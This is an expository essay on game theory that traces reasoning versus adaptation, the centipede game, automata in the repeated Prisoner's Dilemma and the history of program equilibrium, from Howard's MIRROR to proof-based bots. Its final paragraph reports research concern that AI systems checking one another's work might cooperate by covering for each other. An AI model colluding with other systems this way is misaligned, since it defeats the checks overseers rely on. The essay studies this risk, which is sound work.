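Both (stag, stag) and (hare, hare) are Nash equilibria. A hunter who thinks the other will hunt stag with probability *p* expects 2*p* from stag and 1 from hare, so stag is better if *p* is above 1/2.

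Eductive reasoning needs a starting point in the stag hunt, because neither action is dominated and knowing that the other hunter is rational does not help a hunter choose. He can justify hunting stag by expecting the other to do the same, and he can justify hunting hare in the same way. *Dynamic Deliberation* discusses a model by the philosopher Brian Skyrms in which each player begins undecided, with a probability for each of his own actions, and revises these probabilities by a fixed rule. The starting probabilities and the rules are common knowledge, so each player can follow the other's deliberation as well as his own.

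Suppose both hunters start by choosing stag with probability 0.6, and at each step they move halfway towards certainty of choosing the action that is currently better. Stag is better, so the probability rises to 0.8, then 0.9, then 0.95. If they start at 0.4, it falls to 0.2, then 0.1.

On the evolutive route, players do not deliberate. Members of a large population meet in random pairs, and each always hunts the same animal. If a share *s* hunts stag, stag hunters receive an average payoff of 2*s* and hare hunters receive 1. If each hunter leaves copies in proportion to its type's average payoff, a stag-hunting share of 0.60 grows to 0.64, 0.70 and 0.76 over three generations, while a share of 0.40 shrinks to 0.35, 0.27 and 0.17.

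The tipping point is 1/2 in both accounts, but it measures a hunter's belief in the eductive account and a countable share of the population in the evolutive one. Neither account explains the starting point. An evolutive theorist can look for it in the population's history, whereas an eductive theorist has to explain why two hunters who have never met would begin with the same expectations.

Without a shared starting point, the reasoning may never settle. Suppose hunter 1 starts at 0.6 and hunter 2 at 0.3. After one step they are at 0.3 and 0.65, and after two steps at 0.65 and 0.325. The hunter with the higher value changes at every step, forever. If they stop at any point and each takes the action he then considers more likely, one of them hunts stag alone and gets nothing.

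### Programs that have to decide in time

A theorist can leave it vague whether people reason or adapt, but this is harder with programs because someone has to specify what each one computes. An eductive program must work out what its opponent will do, and Binmore's argument against perfectly rational machines shows how this can lead to an endless regress. An evolutive program can be as simple as an instruction to print "stag", but the modeller then has to specify which programs play each other, how payoffs determine the number of copies made of each program, and which new programs can appear.

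In Part II of his article, Binmore explores what is involved in modelling rational players as computing machines, and one of his ideas combines reasoning with adaptation. In the usual evolutionary contest, each program always plays the same strategy. Binmore instead imagines a contest among "master programs" that can choose strategies in many different games, including strategies that nobody has played before. Selection could then produce the ability to reason. He also supposes that programs are penalised for deciding late.

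A made-up example shows how such a penalty could determine when a program stops calculating. Suppose half of the games are easy and give any program a payoff of 2. The other half are hard and give 2 to a program that calculates for at least 20 steps, but only 1 to any other. Each step reduces the payoff by 0.001, and every program calculates up to a fixed limit before it acts.

| Step limit | Average payoff | Cost of calculating | Net payoff |
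|---|---|---|---|
| **5** | 1.5 | 0.005 | 1.495 |
| **50** | 2 | 0.05 | 1.95 |
| **500** | 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

The program with a limit of 50 steps earns the most, so it spreads. If only one game in a hundred is hard, the five-step program earns 1.985 and displaces the 50-step program. No program has to calculate how long to calculate, which would raise the same problem again. The result depends on the mix of games, which fits a wider aim of Binmore's. Dekel reports in *Discussion of "Foundations of game theory" by Kenneth J. Binmore* that Binmore wanted to classify solution concepts by the environments in which it makes sense to apply them.

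### A three-move centipede

Binmore also criticised a standard piece of eductive reasoning, backward induction, which solves a game by starting from the last move and working back to the first. Binmore, in *Rationality and Backward Induction*, illustrates his objection with a game that Robert Rosenthal devised, known as the Centipede. Two players take turns, and at each turn a player either goes down, which ends the game, or goes across. The payoffs below are an illustration that fits the probabilities Binmore gives for his three-move version:

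| Move | Who moves | Payoffs if he goes down |
|---|---|---|
| **1** | Player 1 | 1, 0 |
| **2** | Player 2 | 0, 2 |
| **3** | Player 1 | 3, 1 |

If player 1 goes across at move 3, the game ends with 2 for him and 4 for player 2.

At move 3, player 1 prefers a payoff of 3 to one of 2, so he goes down. Player 2 foresees this and goes down at move 2, since he prefers 2 to 1. Player 1 foresees that too, so he goes down at move 1 and the players get 1 and 0. Both would have done better by reaching move 3.

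Binmore objects that player 1 can judge whether going down is wise only by asking what would happen if he went across. According to the theory, a rational player 1 never goes across. So if player 2 gets to move, he has just seen player 1 act irrationally, and he would be foolish to ignore this when predicting move 3. Going across pays player 2 either 4 or 1, depending on player 1's next move, so it is better than taking 2 if the chance that player 1 goes across again is above 1/3. A model of a player must therefore allow for irrational as well as rational behaviour, even if everyone turns out to be rational.

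The game has other Nash equilibria. In the one that interests Binmore, player 1 goes down at once, but player 2 would go across with probability 1/3 if he had the chance. Player 1's expected payoff from going across and then down is therefore 3 × 1/3 = 1, the same as he gets by going down immediately, so it would be equally rational for him to go across.

### Slips and faults

Whether player 2 should expect another mistake depends on the cause of the first one. Reinhard Selten had modelled mistakes as slips of a trembling hand, which occur independently at each move. If player 1 slips 1 per cent of the time, his unexpected move across doesn't change the chance that he will slip at move 3. Player 2 expects 0.01 × 4 + 0.99 × 1 = 1.03 from going across, so he goes down, as backward induction prescribes.

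Binmore looked for the cause of a bad move in the way a player thinks. If a fault in a machine's program causes one bad move, it may well cause another. Suppose (the example is not Binmore's) that a tenth of the machines in player 1's position always go across because of a fault. The rest are sound, and player 2 cannot tell which kind he faces.

The sound machines cannot all go down immediately in equilibrium. If they did, player 2 would know that any machine that went across was faulty, so he would go across too, and a sound machine could get 3 by imitating a faulty one. The sound machines cannot all go across either, because player 2 would then think a fault unlikely and go down, leaving them with 0.

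In the only equilibrium, a sound machine goes across at move 1 with probability 2/9. Of all machines, 10 per cent then go across because they are faulty, and another 20 per cent are sound and go across. One in three of the machines that go across is therefore faulty, which makes player 2 indifferent. He goes across with probability 1/3, which makes the sound machines indifferent.

If one machine in a thousand is faulty, three in a thousand go across at move 1, but player 2 still goes across with probability 1/3. As faults become rarer, play approaches the equilibrium that interested Binmore rather than the one backward induction selects. This supports his view that there is no sharp break between perfect common knowledge of rationality and a slightly weaker condition.

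Dekel doubts that one can separate faults in reasoning from other differences between players, because no observer can distinguish a player who reasons badly from one who reasons well but has different payoffs. The example supports him, since a machine that always goes across might represent a player who reasons well but wants to maximise the players' total payoff, which rises from 1 to 2, 4 and 6 as the game continues. The calculation would be the same in either case. Backward induction fails here because one move across makes another more likely, whatever the player's reason for going across.

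### The case for reasoning

Eductive theories usually assume common knowledge of rationality. Sugden (1991), in *Rational Choice*, says the main project of game theory is to work out what this assumption implies, and asks whether the assumption is coherent. The Centipede is a hard case because player 2 moves only if player 1 has done something the assumption seems to rule out.

Robert Aumann proved in 1995 that common knowledge of rationality before the game implies that play follows the backward-induction path. He insisted that his result does not cover what players would do off that path. Binmore accepts that such conclusions follow from their premises. But he argues that we cannot say whether it is rational to go down unless we can say something about what would follow a move across. He thinks more elaborate logic will not help, because the disagreement is about which model to use and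 seldom about whether someone has analysed it correctly.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy defends Aumann's position on the ground that common knowledge cannot, by definition, be revised, so an argument in which player 2 changes his mind about player 1 is about common belief instead. It also reports a different defence by the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri, who shows that backward induction requires much less than common knowledge. Each player needs to know only what the next player to move knows.

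In the three-move game, suppose player 2 knows that player 1 is rational, and player 1 knows both that player 2 is rational and that player 2 knows player 1 is rational. Player 1 then goes down. If player 1 had gone across, player 2 could have explained the move without contradiction. Player 2 does not know what player 1 knows, so player 1 might have been a rational player who expected player 2 to go across. Bicchieri's condition is consistent, but it does not fully answer Binmore's objection, since player 2 must still be certain that player 1 will act rationally at move 3.

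Varoufakis (1993), in *Modern and Postmodern Challenges to Game Theory*, builds a sophisticated defence of game theory's method around the Centipede game to show that even this defence fails. Selten, who had different doubts, applied backward induction in 1978 to a chain store that faces a series of possible competitors. By this reasoning, the store should never fight a competitor, because it has no reason to fight the last one. Selten accepted the logic but said that he would fight the early competitors anyway, and that he had never met anyone who claimed they would follow the theory.

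Reasoning still has advantages over adaptation. People can reason about a game that nobody has played before, when there is no past success to copy. According to the encyclopedia, a theory of rational play could also remain accurate after everyone had learned it, because players who expected others to follow the theory would have no reason to depart from it. If people learned a theory that predicted irrational play, they might profit by acting differently, and the prediction would fail.

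The French economist Roger Guesnerie later adopted Binmore's term in *An Exploration of the Eductive Justifications of the Rational-Expectations Hypothesis* (1992). He asked when reasoning alone could bring a market to equilibrium, using the example of farmers who must decide how much to plant before they know the price. For example, suppose the price is 12 minus the total crop, but never below 0, and farmers who expect a price *p* grow a total of *p*/2. The equilibrium price is 8, because farmers who expect 8 grow 4, which makes the price 8.

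Every farmer knows that the price cannot exceed 12. The crop therefore cannot exceed 6, so the price cannot fall below 6. Since all the farmers can work this out, the crop will be at least 3 and the price at most 9. The next two steps give a minimum price of 7.5 and a maximum of 8.25, and further steps narrow the range towards 8.

Farmers who just expect last year's price to repeat produce the same numbers. If they start by expecting 12, the prices over the next four years are 6, 9, 7.5 and 8.25.

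Reasoning and adaptation both fail to reach equilibrium if farmers grow 2*p* instead. The equilibrium price is now 4, but a price of 12 would lead to a crop of 24, which would push the price to 0. The farmers' reasoning therefore rules out no price between 0 and 12. If they expect last year's price and begin with 5, the price goes to 2, then 8, and then alternates between 0 and 12. In this example, both methods succeed only if supply responds less strongly to the price than demand does.

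### Dekel's reply

Binmore had called the foundations of game theory "a mess". He criticised, among other things, the Bayesian approach, in which players assign probabilities to possible states of the world. In Aumann's version, a state includes every player's action. Binmore complained that this leaves no room for conscious choice, because a player's own action is already part of the state. Dekel answers that each player can be uncertain about a state that leaves out her own action. He concedes that this version has no appealing counterpart to the usual assumption that all players start from the same probabilities.

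Dekel agrees that it would be useful to model how players think, perhaps as machines, but disagrees that this approach deserves priority. He argues that every theory begins with something its author finds plausible, such as Binmore's assumption that automata approximate human decision-making well and neural networks do not. In his view, an evolutionary model of machines with occasional faults needs as much justification as a theory of learning or a psychological assumption about how people bargain.

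He suggests that one can also read the work on automata conventionally, as assuming that players prefer simple strategies. He sees some merit in this assumption because it came from computer science and so is less likely to be biased towards the results game theorists want. But he doubts that theorists would agree on reasonable dynamics any more readily than they had agreed on reasonable beliefs. Small changes, such as whether time moves in steps or how mutations occur, can alter a dynamic model's predictions.

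### Evolution among automata

Work on the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma is a good test of this warning. In *Evolutionary Stability in Repeated Games Played by Finite Automata*, Binmore and Samuelson (1991) studied populations of machines playing Abreu and Rubinstein's infinitely repeated game, in which players slightly prefer machines with fewer states. Two copies of ALWAYS D are in equilibrium in that game, and Binmore and Samuelson asked whether a population of them could last.

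Suppose a share *e* of GRIM machines, which cooperate until their opponent defects and then always defect, enters a population of ALWAYS D. GRIM loses one unit to a defector in the first round, but one round doesn't affect an average over infinitely many. GRIM therefore averages 1 against defectors and 2 against other GRIM machines, so its overall average is 1 + *e*, while ALWAYS D averages 1. GRIM's only disadvantage is that it has two states instead of one.

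Volij (2001), in *In defense of DEFECT*, explains that the result depends on when GRIM's extra state counts. Binmore and Samuelson used a modified definition of stability, which counts states only if two machines have exactly the same average payoff against the mixed population. GRIM has a higher average however small the invading share *e* is, so ALWAYS D is not stable. The ordinary definition counts the extra state in every match. If the state costs 0.01, GRIM does better only if *e* is above 0.01, so smaller invasions fail. This definition considers only sufficiently small invasions, so ALWAYS D is stable however low the cost.

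With their definition, Binmore and Samuelson found that a population of only TAT-FOR-TIT machines could survive. TAT-FOR-TIT, which differs from Howard's TAT-FOR-TAT, begins with D and then changes its move whenever its opponent has just defected, so two copies defect once and cooperate from then on. With the payoffs used here, one round of punishment is too little, because ALWAYS D would get 1 and 3 in turn, averaging 2, the same as a cooperator. Two opening defections, as in the cooperative equilibrium of Abreu and Rubinstein's game, solve this problem.

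They also showed that only "utilitarian" outcomes, those with the highest total payoff, survive. In the Prisoner's Dilemma here, that is mutual cooperation. The result extends to populations of different machines, and in some games the highest total requires such a mixture. If a lone defector got 5 instead of 3, for example, two players would do best by taking turns to defect, averaging 2.5 each. Two copies of one machine cannot take turns, because they always make the same move.

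Volij keeps the ordinary definition and reaches the opposite conclusion, proving that ALWAYS D is then the only evolutionarily stable machine. Cooperative machines are not stable because a variant can lose the ability to punish without earning less. For example, the machines in a population might defect twice and then cooperate, returning to the start to punish a defection. A variant that defects twice and then always cooperates has the same number of states and earns the same average payoff of 2, so its share can grow by chance. ALWAYS D averages 5/3 against the original machine but 3 against the variant. Once variants make up more than a quarter of the population, ALWAYS D earns more than both the original machine and the variant.

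The modified definition also oddly lets a machine pass the test without being a best reply to its own copy. But the ordinary definition does not settle the matter either. Volij reports that David Cooper used a weaker form of stability in 1996, which lets mutants do as well as the existing population but no better. Under this weaker definition, with a small penalty for each state, almost any average payoff between those of mutual defection and full cooperation could persist.

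All of these definitions test whether a population would resist invaders, without describing the process that produced it. *Dynamic Stability in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma Played by Finite Automata* (Schlag 1993) models the selection process, with players who discount later payoffs and lose some payoff for each state their machine has. In Volij's model of the process, players in each period look at a sample of the machines others used in the last period and choose a best reply. If the number of states is limited, everyone eventually chooses ALWAYS D.

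The evolutive approach yields cooperation, defection or nearly anything in between, depending on technical choices that are hard to connect with any real environment. Dekel worried about this kind of sensitivity, and also objected to the infinite game itself. People may treat a long game as endless, but in an evolutionary model players reproduce according to the payoffs they actually receive. In a game of 100 rounds, GRIM's loss in the first round lowers its average payoff. Even with no penalty for its second state, GRIM would do better than a population of defectors only if it made up just over 1 per cent of that population.

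### What keeps a population of MIRRORs in place

Howard's stable population of MIRRORs has an evolutive justification because it depends on selection, not on the programs' reasoning about each other. Reasoning alone would not lead players to MIRROR, since a player who knew his opponent was rational still would not know whether to expect MIRROR or ALWAYS D.

Howard's account of how MIRROR spreads includes no penalty for its longer program. Suppose the extra length lowers its payoff by *k* per match relative to ALWAYS D, where *k* is between 0 and 1. If a share *p* of the population are MIRRORs and the rest are defectors, a MIRROR averages 1 + *p* − *k* and a defector averages 1. MIRROR now spreads only if *p* is above *k*, so a population of defectors can resist a small invasion, as in Volij's analysis.

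A population of MIRRORs is also stable, since each gets 2 − *k* from a copy, while any other program gets at most 1 from a MIRROR. Cooperative automata can slowly lose their ability to punish, because an automaton's partner responds only to its moves, and losing a punishing state doesn't change those moves while both cooperate. MIRRORs avoid this because losing the instruction to defect would change a MIRROR's text, and every other MIRROR would then defect against it.

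Selection can therefore explain why MIRRORs persist once they are common, but not how they became common if their extra length reduces their payoff at all. Chance, or an agreement among programmers to use the same text, would have to produce the first copies and raise their share above *k*.

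## How much of program equilibrium was already known?

An equilibrium like the one between two MIRRORs is now called a "program equilibrium". The name comes from Moshe Tennenholtz's *Program Equilibrium* (2004), a short article published sixteen years after Howard's. Tennenholtz describes a game in which each player submits a program that can read the other players' programs. A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of this game. With two players, the game is essentially Rubinstein's machine game, except that programs can also choose actions at random.

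### Tennenholtz's program and MIRROR

Tennenholtz's program for the Prisoner's Dilemma cooperates if the two players' programs are the same and defects otherwise. Two players who submit it are in equilibrium for the same reason as two players who send MIRROR.

The programs differ in how they make the comparison. MIRROR receives only its opponent's text and has to rebuild its own from a stored passage. Tennenholtz's language has built-in names for every player's program and for the program's own text, so a single condition can make the comparison that takes Howard 37 lines of BASIC. Kleene's theorem would make these names unnecessary in a general programming language. But Tennenholtz's language has no loops, so it cannot express every computable task and the theorem does not apply.

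Tennenholtz traces his idea to von Neumann's 1945 report on the design of the EDVAC computer. He takes from it the idea that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs, or the program itself, can read. Howard's algorithm A"A" also depends on this double role, since it contains the same passage twice, once as instructions and once as data.

The built-in comparison prevents accidents like ONE SPACE, which cooperates with MIRROR but not with its own copies because its stored passage is out of date. Tennenholtz's program has no stored passage, so if someone adds a space to it, the modified program still recognises its own copies and defects against the original, as TWO SPACES does.

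### Rubinstein's exercise

Rubinstein had already gone beyond the Prisoner's Dilemma in 1998. He calls an outcome of a two-player game enforceable if each player has a punishing action, one that prevents the other from getting more than in that outcome, whatever the other plays. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, (C, C) and (D, D) are enforceable, with D as the punishing action. The outcome (C, D) is not, because the cooperator gets 0 and could always get at least 1 by defecting.

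Rubinstein states that every enforceable outcome is an equilibrium outcome of the machine game. He leaves the proof as an exercise, which asks for two machines that recognise each other. Howard's P and Q can serve as these machines if their actions are changed. Let (*x*₁, *x*₂) be the enforceable outcome, and let *z*₁ and *z*₂ be the two players' punishing actions. The programs are:

- P, for player 1, plays *x*₁ if its opponent's text is Q and *z*₁ otherwise.
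- Q, for player 2, plays *x*₂ if its opponent's text is P and *z*₂ otherwise.

When P meets Q, the outcome is (*x*₁, *x*₂). If player 1 sends any other program, Q plays *z*₂. Player 1's program may then print an action, or run forever and leave him with his default, but no action earns him more against *z*₂ than he gets from (*x*₁, *x*₂). The same reasoning applies to player 2, so P and Q are in equilibrium.

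The converse is false, because some equilibrium outcomes of the machine game are not enforceable. Matching Pennies has no enforceable outcome, because one player always loses 1 and could win 1 against any fixed action of his opponent. But suppose that player 1's default action is heads, player 2's is tails, and player 2 sends the Liar, which runs player 1's program and shows the opposite side. If player 1's program never halts, neither does the Liar, and the default actions differ too. Player 1 therefore loses 1 whatever he sends, and player 2 cannot win more than 1, so any program player 1 sends is in equilibrium with the Liar. A program that reads its opponent's code can choose a punishment to suit the opponent's action, which a fixed punishing action cannot do.

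### Mixed strategies and more players

Tennenholtz's main theorem is that, in games with any number of players who can choose their actions at random, the payoffs of program equilibria are exactly those that are feasible and individually rational. A set of payoffs is feasible, in Tennenholtz's sense, if the players can obtain it by choosing their actions independently, possibly at random. It is individually rational if every player gets at least his threat point, which is the lowest expected payoff the others can hold him to when he makes the best reply to what they do.

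In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both threat points are 1. Cooperating costs a player 1 and gives the other player 2, whatever the other does. If player 1 cooperates with probability *p* and player 2 with probability *q*, player 1 therefore expects 1 − *p* + 2*q* and player 2 expects 1 − *q* + 2*p*. Suppose *p* is 3/4 and *q* is 1. Player 1 expects 2.25 and player 2 expects 1.5. The players can sustain these payoffs by both submitting a program with the following instructions:

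1. If the other player's program differs from this one, defect.
2. If this is player 1's program, cooperate with probability 3/4.
3. If this is player 2's program, cooperate.

Player 2 does worse than player 1 in this bargain, but he cannot gain by changing his program alone, since any other program gets him at most 1. Many other bargains are also equilibria, including one in which player 1's expected payoff is 2.5 and player 2's is only 1. Rubinstein's result for this game covers only mutual cooperation and mutual defection. As with MIRROR, the players still have to agree on a text beforehand.

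Both players submit the same text here but act differently, because Tennenholtz's language lets a program check which player submitted it. This removes the need for a pair like P and Q and makes the method easy to extend to more players. Tennenholtz's example of a Prisoner's Dilemma is a decision about whether to let others use one's disk space. Suppose three people face this decision, and sharing lowers the sharer's payoff by 2 but raises everyone's payoff by 1, including his own. If all share, each gets 3 − 2 = 1. A person who kept his own space while the others shared would get 2. But if all three submit a program that shares only when the three texts are identical, anyone who switches to a different text stops the other two from sharing and gets at most 0.

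Tennenholtz's written proof shows that every feasible and individually rational payoff is an equilibrium payoff. The other half of the theorem follows from the limits on his programs, which can test whether two players' programs are identical but cannot examine a text or compare it with a stored one. In a two-player game, a program therefore has one response to its own copy and one to all other texts. A player getting less than his threat point could submit a new text that plays a best reply to the second response, and so get at least his threat point.

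In Matching Pennies, both threat points are 0 and the payoffs always add up to 0, so each player's expected payoff is 0 in every program equilibrium. The Liar cannot be written in Tennenholtz's language. Even in a richer language, it could read a player's probabilities but could not predict how a fair coin would land.

Tennenholtz notes in a footnote that his theorem does not cover payoffs that require the players to coordinate their random choices. In the Battle of the Sexes, two players could average 1.5 each by tossing a coin they both see and playing (*a*, *a*) on heads and (*b*, *b*) on tails. If they randomize independently, the highest equal payoff they can average is 0.75 each, when both play *a* with probability 1/2. *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time* reports that Kalai and colleagues later proved a general theorem for correlated play, using a broader model of commitment.

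### What the simpler language leaves out

Tennenholtz's programs have no loops, so they always halt and he needs no default action. He adds that other languages would also work, provided every program reaches an action whatever the other programs are. Howard had required the same in the looser version of his tournament. In Tennenholtz's model, a program with a syntax error earns its author a very low payoff, so nobody has a reason to submit one.

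Tennenholtz's language also excludes most of the programs the earlier authors studied. Programs written in it cannot store another program's text, as SELECTIVE does, or run their opponents, as PREDICTOR and DIAGONAL do. He says that this simplified language involves no loss of generality. That is reasonable for showing which payoffs can occur in equilibrium, but the problems of prediction and best reply that Binmore, Anderlini and Canning studied do not arise in his language.

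*Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time* again allows general programs. It multiplies a player's payoff by a number slightly below 1 for every step the player's program takes. A program that never halts earns its player nothing, whereas under Rubinstein's rule an endless simulation could be the best way to play.

Tennenholtz had a practical motive that the earlier authors lacked. He was writing about internet commerce, where people already used software agents, such as the eBay proxies that bid for them. If one computer runs all the agents, it can ensure that the text a program reads is the one its opponent runs. A programmer could therefore build what Binmore pictured as numbers written on foreheads.

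### Which Howard did Tennenholtz mean?

Tennenholtz says his work has some similarities to several earlier lines of research, but that they are "mostly superficial". He mentions models in which a mediator helps players communicate, and the work of Neyman and Rubinstein on automata with limited memory. He sees a closer connection to the folk theorems for repeated games, because his programs carry out the same kind of punishment in a game played once. He also says program equilibrium makes precise the conditional moves discussed by Howard and Danielson, and refers to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy for an overview.

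The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry of 2001 and the 2003 version discuss Danielson together with Nigel Howard, who developed metagame theory and is probably not the Howard who wrote MIRROR. J. V. Howard's paper appears only in a later edition. Tennenholtz's manuscript lists 16 references, which include nothing by either Howard, McAfee, Binmore or Anderlini, and do not include Rubinstein's 1998 book. For Tennenholtz's published article, the MaRDI mathematics database lists Neyman's and Rubinstein's papers on automata, but nothing by Howard. Tennenholtz may well have found the program on his own.

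Cooperation arises in a different way in Nigel Howard's theory. He starts from the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma and lets Column choose one of four rules for responding to Row's action: always cooperate, always defect, imitate Row, or do the opposite. Row then chooses a response to each rule. In one equilibrium, Column imitates, and Row cooperates with an imitator but defects against the other three rules, so both get 2. Column would get at most 1 by switching to another rule, and Row would get 1 by defecting against an imitator.

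The encyclopedia raises the problem of how two players would decide who chooses the imitation and who responds to it. Tennenholtz avoids this problem because both players choose from the same set of programs. But he overstates when he says that program equilibrium gives a meaning to "I will cooperate if you will cooperate". His program follows Rubinstein's rule of cooperating only with a player like oneself, so it defects against ALWAYS C, which would cooperate with it.

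Later authors disagree about who deserves the credit. Van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2011), in *Program equilibrium*, say that Howard introduced the concept in 1988 and Tennenholtz formalised it further. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, say that Tennenholtz introduced the setting first. Van der Hoek and colleagues are closer to the truth, though McAfee's manuscript is older than Howard's paper. The cooperative equilibrium was known by 1988, and Rubinstein had defined the two-player game and stated a general result by 1998. Tennenholtz contributed the name, the extension to random choices and more players, and an exact description of the payoffs that can occur.

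### Cooperating on proof

Two copies of Tennenholtz's program, like two MIRRORs, stop cooperating if someone adds even a comment to one of them, as Critch (2016) notes in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*. One remedy is for a program to look for a proof that its opponent will cooperate. Bárász and colleagues (2014) developed this approach in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, which cites the papers by Anderlini, Howard and Canning.

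The basic program, FairBot, cooperates if a given formal system can prove that its opponent cooperates with it, and otherwise defects. When FairBot meets its own copy, each seems to need a proof about the other before it can act. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) explains why they nevertheless cooperate, using a theorem of the logician Martin Löb. Let *P* be the statement that FairBot cooperates with its copy. The argument, with Löb's proof filled in, is as follows:

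1. The system can prove "if *P* has a proof, then *P* is true", because FairBot's instructions tell it to cooperate if there is such a proof.
2. By the method Gödel used for his formula, one can construct a statement *L* that amounts to "if *L* has a proof, then *P* is true".
3. If *L* had a proof, the system could also prove that *L* has a proof. Together these would give a proof of *P*. The system can carry out this reasoning itself, so it can prove "if *L* has a proof, then *P* has a proof".
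4. Steps 1 and 3 together give "if *L* has a proof, then *P* is true". This is *L*, so the system has now proved *L*.
5. The system can therefore prove that *L* has a proof, and from this and *L* it obtains *P*.

So there is a proof that FairBot cooperates with its copy, and both cooperate. If *P* is the statement that both programs cooperate, the same argument works for a FairBot with an extra space in its text. Extra spaces no longer matter, because the proof is about what the programs do.

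FairBot cannot search for proofs of every length, because it would never halt if no proof existed. Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. Duclaux and colleagues describe DupocBot ("Defect Unless Proof of Cooperation"), which considers only proofs up to length *k*. There are finitely many of these, so DupocBot always halts, and two copies cooperate if *k* is large enough. If the formal system proves only true statements, no opponent can get a payoff of 3 by defecting against DupocBot, so two DupocBots are in equilibrium.

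DupocBot is consistent with the theorem that no program can always tell how another will behave. It defects whenever it finds no short proof that the other program will cooperate, so it will sometimes defect against a program that would have cooperated. It also cooperates with ALWAYS C if it can find the proof, so ALWAYS C earns 2 in a population of DupocBots and can spread by chance, as it can among TIT FOR TATs. Defectors could then exploit ALWAYS C. MIRROR prevents this by defecting against every program whose text differs from its own.

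### Simulation and partial information

The other main remedy is a program that occasionally cooperates at random instead of simulating its opponent. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2019) presented it as an answer to the fragility of Tennenholtz's equilibrium. Suppose the program cooperates at random one time in ten, and its opponent cooperates with probability *r*. The program then cooperates with probability 0.1 + 0.9*r*, so the payoff formula for the Prisoner's Dilemma gives the opponent an expected 1 − *r* + 2(0.1 + 0.9*r*) = 1.2 + 0.8*r*. The opponent does best by always cooperating, which earns 2. A copy of Oesterheld's program also earns 2, so two copies are in equilibrium.

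Proof and simulation both let people write their programs separately, but those people may not all choose the same method. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) addresses this problem and cites both Howard and McAfee.

In *Parametric Open Source Games*, Todorov, ten Napel and Müller (2026) replace programs with lists of adjustable numbers. Each player chooses a list, and all the lists together determine how each player acts. They calculate how strongly the players' choices must affect one another before selfish players who improve their payoffs in small steps move towards cooperation. A simple example, not from their paper, shows how such a threshold can arise. Suppose that cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 2. Two players choose numbers *x* and *y* between 0 and 1. Player 1 cooperates with probability (1 −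 *c*)*x* + *cy*, and player 2 with probability (1 − *c*)*y* + *cx*. If player 1 raises *x* by 0.01, his own extra cooperation lowers his payoff by 0.01(1 − *c*), but player 2's extra cooperation raises it by 0.02*c*. He gains if *c* is above 1/3, and so does player 2 when he raises *y*.

Duclaux and colleagues ask instead what happens when programs have less information about each other. In their model, a program receives a belief about its opponent (a probability for each possible program) instead of the opponent's text. If the belief always identifies the opponent with certainty, this is the usual game between programs. If the belief is the same for every opponent, each program can only choose an action as in the original game. Between these extremes, two opponents may produce the same belief, and a program must then treat them alike. For example, a program that could not tell its own copy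 from ALWAYS D could not cooperate with the copy without also cooperating with the defector. In their experiments with the Prisoner's Dilemma, more information allowed more cooperation in equilibrium, and selection also led to more cooperation.

Howard and Tennenholtz presented mutual cooperation as the desirable outcome. Duclaux and colleagues are concerned with AI systems that check one another's work. If those systems cooperated by covering for each other, the checks would fail, so the designer may want to limit what the programs can learn about each other.
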